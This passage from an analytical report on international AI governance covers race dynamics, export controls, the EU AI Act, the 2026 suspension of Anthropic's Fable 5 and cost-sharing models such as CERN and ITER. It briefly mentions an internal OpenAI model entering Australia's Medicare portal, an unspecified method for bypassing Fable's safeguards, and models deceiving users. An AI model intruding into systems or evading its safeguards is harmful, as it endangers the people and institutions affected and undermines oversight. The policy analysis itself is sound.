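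Safety research is the usual example of a best-shot good in AI. Once a laboratory finds and publishes a reliable way to stop a model from deceiving its users, every developer can apply it. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposes a joint Safety Project because AI safety is a public good and may be underfunded by default. The project would give researchers exceptional computing resources and access to models. Perceptions of AI risk differ around the world, so governments and companies already concerned about the risks would probably lead it. Other states' reluctance to join is no great obstacle to a best-shot good, because they can use the results later.

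This classification can be disputed. Research often advances through many small findings, which makes it closer to a summation good. Its results are also uncertain, so extra attempts raise the chance of success. If each project has a 30% chance of succeeding, there is a 66% chance that at least one of three independent projects will succeed. Companies may also keep their results secret. Abecassis (2024), in *Global Governance of Digital Economy*, follows the economist Paul Romer in describing ideas as only partly excludable, meaning that their owners can limit access to them but not prevent it entirely. A safety technique that a company keeps as a trade secret is not a global public good until it leaks or the company publishes it. Even a published technique protects people only if developers use it, so the safety of the models in use may still depend on the least careful developer.

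Incident response requires several different kinds of goods. Early warning depends on the country where the incident begins. Barrett writes that the Chinese authorities kept severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) secret during the outbreak and that other countries lost the chance to defend themselves. China had no legal duty to report the disease, because the health regulations of the time covered only plague, cholera and yellow fever. Any AI warning system would have the same weakness if it left out a country with major developers. Repairing the exploited software is a best-shot good, because one effective patch can serve every user. Each company and agency then has to install the patch, and some governments will need help doing so.

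Technical standards seem easiest to agree on when they solve a coordination problem, where hardly anyone gains from using a different standard. An agreed scale for the severity of AI incidents would fit this description, as do the aviation rules that give pilots and air traffic controllers a common language. A standard that requires three months of testing before release would need enforcement like any other limit, because a developer can gain by skipping the tests while its rivals comply. Regions may also adopt different standards even when a common one would be easy to follow. Barrett explains the separate television standards of Europe and North America partly by noting that firms may earn more in a smaller market with less competition. American and Chinese AI companies could have similar reasons for keeping their systems incompatible.

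Some aims do not fit the classification. Anomaly criticises Barrett for extending it to a ban on genetic enhancement, since public goods are supposed to be outcomes that people recognise as beneficial whatever their moral views. The same objection applies to proposals for AI that reflects "human values". Nearly every government wants to avoid an engineered pandemic, but governments disagree about what a chatbot should tell people about religion or politics, so an outcome that one considers a success may be a loss to another.

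### How far the EU's rules reach

A state that cannot give orders in another country can still withhold things people there want, such as access to its customers, chips or AI models. This gives large economies influence well beyond their borders, though each kind of leverage has limits.

The European Union sets conditions on access to its market. Its AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on that market, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a company to withdraw a model from the market.

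This gives the EU leverage over American and Chinese companies that want European customers, but much less over companies that can do without them. The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service, so the internal OpenAI model that entered Australia's Medicare portal would probably have been exempt from most of its requirements. Incident reports under the Act go to European authorities, so they would not have given Australia a right to a warning.

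European rules can spread further through what the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". A company may apply an EU rule worldwide if running one version of its product is cheaper than running two. This is plausible for precautions that developers take during training, since training a second model for other markets would be very expensive. It is less plausible for decisions about release, because a company can offer a service in some countries and not others. In 2024 Meta withheld from users in the EU new versions of its Llama models that could process images, citing regulatory uncertainty. That decision kept a product from Europeans without giving the rest of the world any extra protection.

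Other governments may also copy European law. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, likewise places special duties on high-risk uses and requires large foreign providers to appoint a local representative. This spreads rules without a treaty, but each government can choose which parts to copy.

### Chips and access to models

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and of equipment for making them. Its rules also cover many chips made abroad with American technology, including by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the leading ones. But the United States could not cut off every source of supply alone. The Dutch company ASML is the only company that makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and Japanese companies supply other essential tools. In 2023, after American officials pressed them,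 the Dutch and Japanese governments added their own restrictions.

The controls have made computing power scarcer for Chinese developers, but those developers still build strong models. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 limits and which the United States restricted in 2023. The model that helped Hugging Face analyse its July intrusion was also Chinese. Chip controls may hold back a foreign model's capabilities, but they do nothing to improve its safeguards, and the foreign developer and its government still decide how carefully to release it. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* objects to export controls and exclusive rules made by "small cliques" because they put national interests ahead of common goods. That objection has some merit if the aim is a shared level of safety, but a government that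 regards China as a military rival may have another aim.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that on 12 June 2026 the government ordered the company to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for every customer, including Americans. Until then, US export controls had focused on chips and tools, not on access to AI itself, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

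The government gave no details of its concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the Commerce Department had imposed the rule in a private letter requiring US permission for any foreign access. The department eased some of the limits on Mythos on 26 June and lifted the rest on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to work with the government on protocols for future models. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) adds that OpenAI accepted a similar request to limit the first release of its new models to trusted partners.

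This is good evidence that the government of a host state can cut off the whole world's access to a model within hours. No foreign regulator could have done the same. But the order would have been useless against an open-weight model. It was also crude, because Anthropic could not exclude only foreigners at such short notice. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide, advises companies to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality.

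It is less clear whether the order made anyone safer. Anthropic said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same software flaws without any trick. The company had an interest in making that argument, but if Anthropic was right, attackers lost very little. Critics cited by NDTV Profit complained that the shutdown gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up. Ghaffary and Eastland report doubts about whether export control law covers access to a model, so a court may find that the government has less power than it used in June.

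### Could a few host states do most of the work?

A handful of governments have authority over nearly all frontier developers, though other governments may still have more to contribute than this suggests. The United States and China could require developers to test models, secure their weights and report incidents, and these rules would apply to most of the models that could cause the worst harm. Both countries are also large enough to gain a great deal from their own precautions. UN peacekeeping is somewhat similar. Barrett notes that the permanent members of the Security Council decide which operations to support and pay most of the cost, and that the more widely the costs are shared, the more pressure there is to change who decides.

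Host governments have not yet done all they can to regulate frontier AI at home, so it is too early to say that national regulation has failed. Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks for frontier AI in 2025, but that most risk management remains voluntary and only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn such practices into law.

The argument's weakness is that if even a few countries can build dangerous models, none of them can contain the risk alone. However strict the safeguards in California, the United States could still face a dangerous model from Hangzhou, and China has the same problem with American models. Either country could be the weakest link in containment, so they would need some understanding between them even if no other country joined. The group may also grow. The largest training runs are becoming more expensive, but matching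 a given capability tends to become cheaper as methods and chips improve. A dozen countries may be able to build a model a few years after only two could, and an agreement limited to the original two would then leave out most of the possible weak links.

Host states also make these decisions on their own. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards, yet British customers lost access to the model along with everyone else. According to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the suspension raised the question of technological sovereignty and pointed to a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips. If other governments respond to heavy-handed control by building their own frontier models, there will be more host states.

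The concentration of frontier developers in the United States and China is therefore a strong argument for a small agreement on the security and release of frontier models, but a weak argument for leaving everything to those two states. Even if the 20 countries that signed the September declaration with the EU adopted well-designed rules, an American or Chinese developer that didn't need their customers could ignore them. But those countries also have the hospitals that would detect an engineered disease and the networks that would need repair after an attack, and neither the United States nor China can run those for them.

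## When competition deters states from acting alone

The United States and China can each impose strict rules on their own developers, but either may decline to do so for fear that the other would use the delay to get ahead. How hard that fear is to overcome depends largely on what a state would gain by racing while its rival was careful.

### Two games

Suppose two states each decide whether to develop AI carefully, accepting some delay, or to race. The table shows what a state gets from each outcome in two standard games, with higher numbers being better.

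| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| It is careful and so is its rival | 3 | 3 |
| It races against a careful rival | 4 | 2 |
| It is careful against a racing rival | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival is careful, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both were careful. More trust wouldn't change this. If a state thinks its rival will be careful with probability *p*, it expects 3*p* from being careful and 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 1, from racing. Racing is better by 1 even if the state is certain that its rival will be careful. A penalty of more than 1 for racing would make being careful the better choice, provided that someone can detect racing and impose the penalty.

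The stag hunt takes its name from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only together, while any of them can catch a hare alone. In this game, a state that expects its rival to be careful prefers to be careful too, because it gets 3 instead of the 2 it would get by racing. If *p* is the probability that the rival is careful, being careful is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so being careful is better whenever *p* is above one half. Nobody has to threaten penalties, but each state needs assurance that its rival will probably be careful. Without it, two states that would both rather be careful may race because they mistrust each other.

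Whether states face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends partly on how dangerous they think racing is. Suppose that the 4 in the prisoner's dilemma is the value of winning safely, and that racing against a careful rival carries a probability *d* of a disaster that leaves the racer with 0. Racing is then worth 4(1 − *d*). Once *d* passes 25%, this is less than the 3 each state gets when both are careful, and the game becomes a stag hunt. At 50%, racing is worth 2, as in the table. Two governments that agree on the value of winning can therefore face different games if they disagree about the risk, and one government that thinks disaster is unlikely is enough to make both race.

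Governments may not hold back even if they fear disaster. In standard investment theory, it is better to wait when a mistake would be costly and irreversible, but *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a large advantage for the winner reduces the value of waiting. In its model, players can end up racing however large the shared catastrophe would be. This may be because, as in a stag hunt, a state that expects its rival to race will be exposed to the danger anyway, so the danger gives it much less reason to hold back.

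Others deny that racing serves a country's interests at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) examines the view that a government, usually the American one, should try to reach artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) before anyone else. Such a government would avoid regulating its own developers and try to slow its competitors. The paper argues that this policy has severe problems even when judged only by national self-interest and from a position that shares much of its supporters' outlook. If that is right, governments may be racing because they have misjudged their own interests, and persuading them could achieve more than penalties would.

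### Racing to the precipice

Real developers can choose how careful to be, and there are more than two of them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams each choose their level of caution while trying to build the first transformative AI.

Each team has a randomly assigned capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*. It chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* is 1, it regards a rival's success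 as no better than a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so it gains *εse*/*μ* from the cut. But the cut also adds a risk of *ε* in the cases where the team would have won anyway. Those cases have probability 1/*n*, so the added risk lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*) in the first case and zero in the second.

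Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Setting *μ* to 1 in their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster, which illustrate the model and are not forecasts:

| Teams | Enmity | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
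| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Less enmity means less risk in every version of the model. When no team knows any capabilities, halving enmity reduces risk exactly as much as halving the number of teams, because the two enter the formula only as a product. Extra teams usually add risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking (a high *μ*). In that case, only weak teams take large risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

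More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own, because a team that learns it is weak will take risks to catch up. When every team knows all the capabilities, the leader needs only to stay ahead of the runner-up, so its safety level can be as high as its lead divided by *e*, which leaves little room for caution in a close race.

This is consistent with the stag hunt, in which information about a rival's precautions can make care possible, because the danger in the race model comes from information about a rival's capability. Ideally, states would learn that a competitor had slowed down without learning how close behind it was. But an inspector who could verify the slowdown would probably also learn a good deal about the competitor's capability.

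The model leaves out a lot. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that it gives every team a payoff of 0 after a disaster, which assumes that a disaster hurts them all equally. The race also happens only once, so no team can reward or punish another's past behaviour. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down, but a company whose customers want reliable software may gain by being careful. Still, the basic mechanism does occur. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max, where pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations, and people died as a result.

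### What kind of governance a race requires

Whether states face a coordination problem or a prisoner's dilemma affects who has to enforce the rules. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) classify forms of governance by who enforces them and by whether they apply to a technology's development, spread or use. If the main difficulty is coordination, professional norms and shared standards may be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, strong states or international bodies have to supply rewards and sanctions. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager expect AI to be closer to a prisoner's dilemma because they assume that commercial advances will quickly find military uses and that states will turn AI-driven economic growth into power.

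Under those assumptions, scientists' self-restraint will not last. After a temporary moratorium on recombinant DNA research, biologists met at Asilomar, California, in 1975 and agreed on safety measures. Emery-Xu and colleagues think such arrangements work when a profession agrees on its aims and neither profit nor national security outweighs its members' disapproval. A later Asilomar conference on AI produced principles but no concrete measures to contain risk.

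National rules work better, especially when they govern how people use AI. If France protects its citizens' privacy and the United States does not, most of the harm falls on Americans. But a country that restrains its own AI developers may fall behind one that takes fewer precautions. National rules are also hard to enforce against secretive defence establishments, and governments sometimes exempt them. The article concludes that some form of international governance will be necessary, but that it is too soon to tell which form is most feasible. It also finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. That is a bad sign for a treaty limiting AI development, though there are few historical cases to judge by.

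Timing may matter too. A state that does not know whether it will win a race has reason to accept limits that would protect the loser. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare such a state to someone behind John Rawls's veil of ignorance, who chooses rules without knowing their own place in society. As the state grows more confident of winning, it will want fewer limits, or only ones that keep others out.

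### Regulatory arbitrage

A government may also fear that a strict rule will drive its developers abroad. If a company can build the same model in a country with laxer rules, the strict country loses jobs and tax revenue while its people are still exposed to the model's risks. The threat of this regulatory arbitrage can deter even a government that is not trying to outcompete other states from regulating alone. But moving is also expensive. If a rule costs a developer $50 million a year and relocation costs $200 million, moving saves money only if the rule lasts more than four years and the new host does not copy it.

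Corporate tax shows what happens when companies can move profits easily. The economists Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimate that multinational companies shift more than a third of the profits they make outside their home countries to tax havens, often by changing little more than their accounts. They also calculate that the global average corporate tax rate fell from 49% in 1985 to 24% in 2018. In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum rate of 15%, but in 2025 the G7 governments agreed to exempt American-owned groups from parts of the scheme.

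Shipping is a more encouraging example. Owners can register a ship in a country they have almost no connection to, and Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's shipping capacity. But since 1982, European port authorities have jointly inspected visiting ships wherever they are registered, so a ship that needs to unload in Rotterdam cannot escape inspection by changing its registration.

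The EU's AI Act works like a port inspection, because it applies to any company that sells AI in Europe. A rule on training or internal testing applies only where the work happens, so a developer could avoid it by moving. Moving a frontier developer is harder than moving profits, though, because it needs specialist staff, large data centres and a great deal of electricity.

So far, AI developers have threatened to relocate more often than they have done so, but several cases suggest that the fear of relocation can weaken a rule even if nobody moves. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said within days that it had no plans to leave. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the French company Mistral lobbied for looser EU rules on general-purpose models by arguing that strict ones would hinder European firms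 trying to catch up. In 2024 opponents of a California safety bill warned that it would drive developers away, and the governor vetoed it. He signed a lighter law the next year, and OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco.

The clearest moves abroad by AI developers have been responses to restrictions on chips and investment, not to safety rules. Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and the *Financial Times* reported that year that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres to use Nvidia chips. Developers can evidently move training when they have a strong enough reason. For now, common minimum safety rules among the few countries with enough chips and electricity would remove most of the incentive to move, but the large data centres under construction in the Gulf will give developers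 more places to go.

### What 2026 showed about the race

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies, most of them American, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The statement describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing that research, but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. They include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

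Signatories' comments fit both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* quotes Shantanu Jain of OpenAI, who wrote that companies and countries have an individual interest in accelerating even if humanity does not, which is a prisoner's dilemma. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, valued the statement for creating common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, which players in a stag hunt lack. Others had doubts, including Danny Sawyer of Google, who thought pacing might do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The statement is good evidence that people inside the companies feel competitive pressure, but weaker evidence that they would agree on how to respond.

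Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, companies in democracies would coordinate on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to admitting the evaluators, the only step it could take alone. Altman promised to match it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, also endorsed the call. Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

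Governments were much less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown for fear of losing ground to China, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Homeland Security Newswire. Leavy (2026) agreed with him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. In China, the state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. A newspaper does not speak for the Chinese government, but the complaint had some basis, since Amodei wanted to keep chips from China and insisted that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). China would have less to gain from a slowdown designed to keep it behind than from the equal 3s in the table. The two governments did agree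 that month on a channel for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller step than slowing down.

### Pauses without an agreement

In June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause only if several well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions (Fortune, 2026). According to Coinlive, the company argued that slowing down alone could backfire by letting less cautious developers catch up. On 30 November Anthropic nevertheless announced a delay that did not depend on other developers stopping. It had postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the delay, and that the company would extend it if the work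 was not good enough by January.

Anthropic also stopped using new models that advance the frontier to research more capable successors during each model's first 14 days, except for safety work. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better, while Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google's releases came before the announcement, so they don't show how it responded to the delay.

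*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial". Amodei estimates that only a few months usually separate the leading American developers, and that their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company, and between 12% and 23% of the lead over China. The evaluation group METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so a developer may now lose more progress with each week of delay. But smaller-scale research continued, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), and this recovers part of the loss.

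Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is more sceptical, objecting that nobody outside the company saw the original date or can confirm the new one, and that Anthropic released new products on schedule before its stock market listing on 19 November. However, Anthropic's prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. False statements to investors carry legal risk, so the delay is unlikely to be an outright invention. The prospectus also warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress relative to its competitors. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

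Taken literally, the claim that nobody can slow down alone is false. The race model does not imply it, because a leader can use its lead to take more care. Some precautions also benefit the company that takes them. Better security protects Anthropic's own weights from theft, and Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that responsible practices attract staff and push competitors to adopt the same practices, which he calls a "race to the top". The blogger thezvi replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company has to stay near the front to lead by example, and that this encourages others to race too.

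Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. A single American company could not wait that long without losing its lead to domestic competitors. Congress could solve this domestic problem without a treaty by binding every American developer. Amodei has asked it to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers use new models to help build their successors. But if the American lead over China is only six to 12 months, a national law could not provide an extra year or two unless China also slowed or fell further behind.

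Amodei prefers to keep export controls while seeking China's cooperation, partly to lengthen the United States' lead. In the race model, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, so a longer lead allows more caution only if the lead grows proportionally more than enmity. If the controls doubled both, the United States' safety level would stay the same.

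## Sharing the costs

Cost can deter states from acting even when they have no rival to fear. Governments may share costs to fund something that none of them would buy alone, such as a particle accelerator, or to pay another government to follow a rule that would otherwise cost it more than it gained. Proposals for AI include both kinds of cost sharing, and the arguments for the two depend on different facts.

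### When pooling makes sense

Pooling is worthwhile when a project's cost, *C*, is greater than the benefit, *b*, to any single state but less than the sum of the benefits to all of them. This condition resembles the earlier one for precautions, except that the states share the cost of one facility instead of each paying for its own precaution.

Suppose a facility costs 12 and gives each of five states a benefit of 4. No state would build it alone, because the builder would lose 8. The combined benefit is 20, and if the five split the cost equally, each pays 2.4 and gains 1.6. But a state that pays nothing gains the full 4 if the others still build the facility.

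| States that pay | Share of each payer | Net gain of each payer | Net gain of each non-payer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.6 | – |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | −2 | 4, if anyone built it |

Each government would therefore prefer the others to pay, and if three refuse, the remaining two will not build. Restricting use of the facility to the states that pay solves this. Each state then chooses between a gain of 1.6 and nothing, so all five have a reason to pay. A telescope can work this way because its owners can reserve observing time for themselves.

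Exclusion is wasteful, though, when an extra user costs the others nothing. Suppose one of the five states is poor and can pay only 1. If the others insist on 2.4 and exclude it, they pay 3 each and it gets nothing. If they admit it for 1, they pay 2.75 each and it gains 3. Exclusion is even worse when the payers benefit from outsiders' use, as with a vaccine or a fix for widely used software.

Equal shares can also fail when benefits differ. If the five states gain 8, 4, 4, 2 and 2, the last two will refuse to pay an equal share of 2.4, but all five gain more than they pay if each pays 60% of its benefit. Governments could then lower their shares by understating their benefits, so joint projects often base shares on something easier to measure, such as national income.

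### CERN

CERN meets the pooling condition well. Christopher Llewellyn Smith, a former head of the laboratory, writes in Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) that its founders wanted machines that individual countries could not afford, so that European physicists could compete with Americans. They also wanted to encourage cooperation between peoples who had recently been at war.

CERN's 25 member states owe a total of CHF 1.23 billion in 2026. CERN puts Germany's share at 20.4%, or CHF 252 million, and Estonia's at 0.17%, or CHF 2 million. Llewellyn Smith describes a formula that sets the shares based on each member's net national income over the previous three years, with a cap to protect the largest contributors. Almost everyone can use CERN's results, because its founding convention requires it to publish them or make them generally available. Members keep for themselves the benefits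 that are easier to withhold, such as votes and a preference in contracts.

CERN tracks those contracts with a "return coefficient", a country's share of the value of contracts divided by its share of the budget. The United Kingdom pays about 15% of the budget, so if British firms won 10% of the contracts by value, its coefficient would be about 0.67. A country with a coefficient below 1 counts as "poorly balanced". When the lowest bid comes from a well-balanced country, CERN invites the two lowest bidders from poorly balanced countries to match it, provided their bids were within 20% of it. A British firm that had bid 115 could win a contract by matching a French bid of 100. CERN would still pay 100, so the rule spreads the work without raising the price of that contract. Firms in well-balanced countries may become less keen to bid, however. CERN's *Member States' Industrial Returns and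 Statuses* classes Germany and the United Kingdom as poorly balanced for supply contracts in 2026–27, and the two host countries, France and Switzerland, as well balanced.

Even CERN has had long delays. Its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, started in 2008, three years late, and a fault soon shut it down for more than a year.

### ITER

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in the south of France. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. ITER's *FAQs* page argues that no member has the money and technical resources to build it alone. As host, the European Union pays 45.6% of the construction cost and the other six members pay about 9.1% each, according to ITER. Every member receives all the scientific results and intellectual property.

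ITER's members supply about nine-tenths of their contributions as finished components, systems or buildings. This lets each government spend its money at home and train its own industry to build later reactors. American law requires the United States' share of ITER's high-technology components to be at least proportionate to its payments, and it rules out American liability for cost overruns in components made elsewhere, according to the Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025).

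Dividing the work this way is expensive. The reactor's vacuum vessel consists of nine steel sectors. Five come from Europe and four from South Korea, which took over two of Europe's in 2016, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). Llewellyn Smith says that splitting large components between suppliers in different countries has caused technical problems and raised costs, because each supplier has to pay for its own set-up. The project acknowledges that sharing the manufacturing added considerably to its complexity.

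ITER's original plan was to finish construction in 2016 and begin experiments in 2020, at a cost of about $10 billion. Later revisions added $10.4 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service. ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) gives new dates of 2034 for the start of research and 2039 for operation with the full fusion fuel, deuterium and tritium. It cites the pandemic, components that were harder to make than expected, quality problems and optimistic planning as causes, so the division of work explains only part of the delay. Assembly has gone better recently. Workers installed the seventh of nine modules in November 2026, according to Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026), and the last two are due in the first half of 2027.

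Nobody knows exactly what ITER will cost. The project credits each component at a fixed value in an in-house currency, but the member that makes it pays the actual cost. Physics World reported that ITER's director-general declined to give a total in 2024 because of these in-kind contributions. A government considering a similar arrangement for AI would find it hard to tell whether it was getting value for money.

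### The International Space Station

The United States leads the International Space Station, with Russia, Japan, Canada and a group of European countries as partners. Europe and Japan supplied laboratories, and Canada supplied a robot arm. Apart from American payments to Russia, the partners exchange no money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Space Stations*. They settle their debts in equipment and services instead.

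The station's costs also grew. In 1993 NASA estimated that construction would cost $17.4 billion, excluding launches, but the estimate later rose to between $24.1 billion and $26.4 billion. The Congressional Research Service (2002) reported that completion had slipped from June 2002 to April 2006, and the partners did not finish the main assembly until 2011. NASA's Office of Inspector General calculated that by 2014 the United States had spent almost $75 billion on building, operating and reaching the station. Europe, Canada and Japan had expected to spend about $11 billion between them, and there is no reliable figure for Russia.

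Shares of use are similarly unequal. *ISS Hardware Allocation* (2009), a chart on Wikimedia, gives NASA 76.6% of the crew time that it shares with Japan (12.8%), Europe (8.3%) and Canada (2.3%). This excludes partners in practice, because an hour that an astronaut spends on one country's experiment is not available for another's. But a country that pays for most of a project might have built something similar alone, so the station is weaker evidence for pooling than CERN is. Partners may not even have saved NASA much money. *Space Station* (1999), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, warned that letting partners pay their share of operating costs in services might not reduce NASA's funding needs. The American government had political reasons for sharing the station, especially with Russia after the Cold War.

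### Paying states to comply

Suppose that following a rule costs a poor country 5 and benefits it by 2, while the rest of the world gains 8. The country will refuse, since it would lose 3. But if the others pay it between 3 and 8, everyone is better off. The payment buys compliance rather than a share in a facility, and it is wasted if the country would have complied anyway or takes the money and ignores the rule.

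The best-known example is the Multilateral Fund of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals. Developed countries pay into the fund, mostly in line with the UN's scale for its own dues, and developing countries draw on it to meet their obligations. Since it began work in 1991, the fund has approved more than $4 billion of spending and paid out most of it. Governments agreed on a budget of $965 million for 2024 to 2026. The fund's executive committee has seven members from each group of countries, so neither donors nor recipients control it alone.

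The fund pays the "incremental cost" of compliance, meaning the extra cost a country bears because of the treaty, minus any savings. If a refrigerator factory spends $1 million on equipment and retraining so that it can stop using a banned chemical, and saves $200,000 on materials, its incremental cost is $800,000. If the owner expands the factory at the same time, the fund does not pay for the expansion. The fund does not deduct the country's own benefit from a healthier ozone layer, so in the earlier example it would pay the full 5, leaving the country 2 better off.

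Paying people to stop a harmful activity can encourage others to start it. The fund therefore set cut-off dates, the earliest in July 1995, and does not pay to convert production capacity installed after them. Its task was also unusually well suited to this kind of payment, because officials could count the factories, look up the price of replacement equipment and check whether a production line had changed.

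### Who already pays for frontier AI

Private companies pay for frontier training because they expect the models to earn more than they cost, so the condition for pooling costs is not met. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, 77% more than the year before, according to a Tom's Hardware count published after their first-quarter results. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. The $725 billion is several hundred times what CERN's members pay in a year, though much of it goes on data centres that serve customers rather than on training.

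Public money for another frontier model would therefore add little to what investors already fund. The case for sharing costs is stronger among countries without leading developers. No single European government is likely to match the American companies' spending, but several together might afford a model that a foreign government could not switch off, as the American government switched off Fable 5 in June. This supports a regional project rather than a global one, because the countries that already host frontier developers have no reason to help pay for it.

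Investors may also misjudge the returns. If they lost confidence in AI, companies would cut back, but governments worried about the pace of development might welcome that.

### Where shared funding would add something

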